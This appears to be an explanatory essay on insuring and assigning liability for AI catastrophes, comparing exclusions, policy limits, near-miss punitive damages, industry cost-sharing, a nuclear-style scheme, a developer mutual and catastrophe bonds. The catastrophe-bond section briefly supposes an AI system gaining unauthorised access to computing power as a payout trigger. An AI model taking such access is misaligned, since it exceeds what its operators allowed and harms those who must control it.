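Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, CSIS reports. One W.R. Berkley exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. But an insurer may choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

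These exclusions probably remove more cover for moderate harms than for catastrophes, because policies already excluded many of the worst events. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Policies also have limits. A per-claim limit caps the payment for one underlying error, however many people sue. In Trout's example, 100,000 customers suffer a data breach and file 50 lawsuits, but an insurer with a $5 million per-claim limit pays at most $5 million. An aggregate limit caps all payments under the policy over a set period, usually a year. Specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS. If the developer in the illustrative book had a $50 million aggregate limit, its insurer would cover only 500 of its 10,000 moderate incidents, or 0.05 percent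 of the loss from the catastrophe.

None of the insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied covers the combined losses of many firms when a shared model provider fails. The researchers find that this risk clearly fails three of six conditions for insurability. The losses are not independent, they have no clear upper limit, and customers would not pay an adequate premium.

When claims are dependent, the insurer needs so much more capital that the premium becomes too high. Suppose an insurer sells $50 million of cover to each of 1,000 firms, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of claiming the full amount. Expected claims are $500 million a year. If the claims are independent, more than 21 firms will claim in fewer than one year in 1,000, so $1.05 billion is almost always enough. If all the firms use the same model and claim together, the insurer needs $50 billion. If its investors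 want a 10 percent annual return on their capital, each firm must pay about $550,000 a year when the claims are independent and $5 million when they coincide.

Leung and colleagues point out that hurricane insurers can refer to an outside event with a measurable intensity. An AI model, however, can get worse at one kind of task without any visible event, and there is no agreed scale for how bad the failure is.

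Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Such a market could plausibly cover moderate claims. But the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and its growth does not show that insurers could cover a $100 billion loss from the failure of a shared model.

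### Damages for near misses

In the illustrative book, a developer with $20 billion leaves others to bear $80 billion of the catastrophe's cost, an expected $1.6 billion a year. Several proposals would make developers pay for some or all of that cost.

Courts normally award damages only for harm that has happened, and a developer could not pay the damages for a large enough catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil would expand punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's own loss, so that after a near miss the developer pays something for the catastrophe it risked. Trout and colleagues describe the aim as making the developer bear the expected loss from an event that could have been much worse.

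If the developer had one near miss a year on average, an award of $1.6 billion each time would cover the missing part of the expected loss. The award would have to be larger if near misses were rarer, reaching $20 billion, everything the developer owns, at one every twelve and a half years. If they were rarer still, the developer could not pay the full award either.

A court would also have to estimate how close an incident came to catastrophe. Suppose jurors had to decide how likely it was that the attack on Hugging Face would become a $100 billion disaster. If they said 1 in 1,000, the award for the $80 billion that victims would not recover would be $80 million. If they said 1 in 100,000, it would be $800,000. No one has the data to choose between those estimates. The threat of such awards could also encourage developers to hide near misses, or to prevent the visible ones without reducing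 the underlying danger.

Trout and colleagues note that scholars disagree about the benefits of punitive damages. Some would limit or ban them because predictable liability is easier to insure.

### Making other developers pay

Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

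Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and each has an independent 1 in 50 annual chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe. After a catastrophe, all five pay $20 billion each, whichever of them caused it. Ignoring years with two catastrophes, each developer's expected cost is $400 million a year for its own catastrophes and $1.6 billion for the others', or $2 billion in all. The five developers' expected costs then add up to the whole expected loss.

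One worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for part of it. Friedman's main answer is that the other developers should owe nothing until the responsible one has run out of money. That leaves the responsible developer's incentive to take care unchanged, since preventing its own catastrophe still saves it only $400 million a year. Any improvement has to come from the other developers, who would have reason to inspect one another and share safety methods. But they are also competitors with secrets to protect, which may make close monitoring hard.

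In this example, a single catastrophe would also take everything all five developers own. Friedman recognises that even the responsible company's failure could do harm, for instance if the company was close to an important safety discovery or if a less careful competitor bought its technology. He suggests that the other developers could sometimes start paying before the responsible company went bankrupt and treat the money as a loan. That would keep the company operating but bring back some of the moral hazard.

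### The nuclear model

The United States has shared the cost of possible nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover. Commercial insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the third layer.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies this model to AI. Developers would have to insure against events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence; exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer; and limited to a fixed amount.

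That limit works against the aim of charging developers for the largest losses. With the nuclear figures, insurers and the industry would pay $13.5 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe and the government would pay the rest. If the catastrophe had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, insurers and the industry would expect to pay $270 million a year, less than the $400 million that a developer with $20 billion would expect to pay without the scheme. Developers would pay for the rest of the risk only if the government charged a premium for its layer. Trout and colleagues suggest that it could do this and also demand security measures in return for its guarantee. CSIS describes an AI version with a much larger industry layer, in the low tens of billions of dollars.

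CSIS also doubts that AI is similar enough to nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under a single regulator, so it is clear when an accident has happened and whose reactor caused it. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. A law would have to define in advance which failures counted, how large the combined loss had to be, and who would decide. Insurers and the drug company Merck fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

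### A mutual owned by developers

Trout and colleagues think a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, could provide much of the cover and also supervise its members. Nuclear operators already have a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An AI mutual could set conditions for membership and fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for. In his 2025 article, Trout argues that for such an insurer to form, the government would need to require developers to carry catastrophe insurance and stop them from using their own captive insurers instead.

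A mutual with so few members would have trouble raising enough money. If five developers each paid in $2 billion a year, the expected annual loss for each from the illustrative catastrophe, the fund would take ten years to reach $100 billion. The chance that at least one of them would have a catastrophe before then is 64 percent. Members could promise to pay more after a disaster, but it might reduce the value of every AI company. Trout and colleagues expect outside insurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money.

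It is also uncertain how well insurers supervise their customers. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced security requirements inconsistently. Insurers may also have helped finance more attacks by paying ransoms for their customers. A mutual's owners would have a more direct interest in one another's safety, as nuclear operators do, but they would also be setting their own rules.

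### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in financial markets have far more money than insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers use catastrophe bonds to draw on that money. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive yearly payments from the developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which the fund would release for compensation. Developers with worse safety ratings would make higher payments, so a developer could save money by becoming safer.

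The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would ask for annual payments of 10 to 14 percent in return. At those rates, five developers paying $10 million a year each would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The proposal estimates that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only a twentieth of the losses from the illustrative catastrophe. Bonds for the uncovered $80 billion would cost the developer $8 billion to $11 billion a year at the same rates, which is five to seven times the expected loss they covered.

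Choosing the event that triggers payment is harder for AI than for earthquakes. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but could leave victims without money for years. A technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would be faster but might not pay out after a real disaster, or might pay out after a harmless event. If the trigger were total AI losses across the industry, nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to be careful.

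Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because the disasters they cover, such as hurricanes, have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time, so investors could lose money on both the bonds and their shares. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against those shares. It adds that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But developers know much more about their models than investors do, as Trout and colleagues point out, so investors might refuse to buy even if the risk were low.
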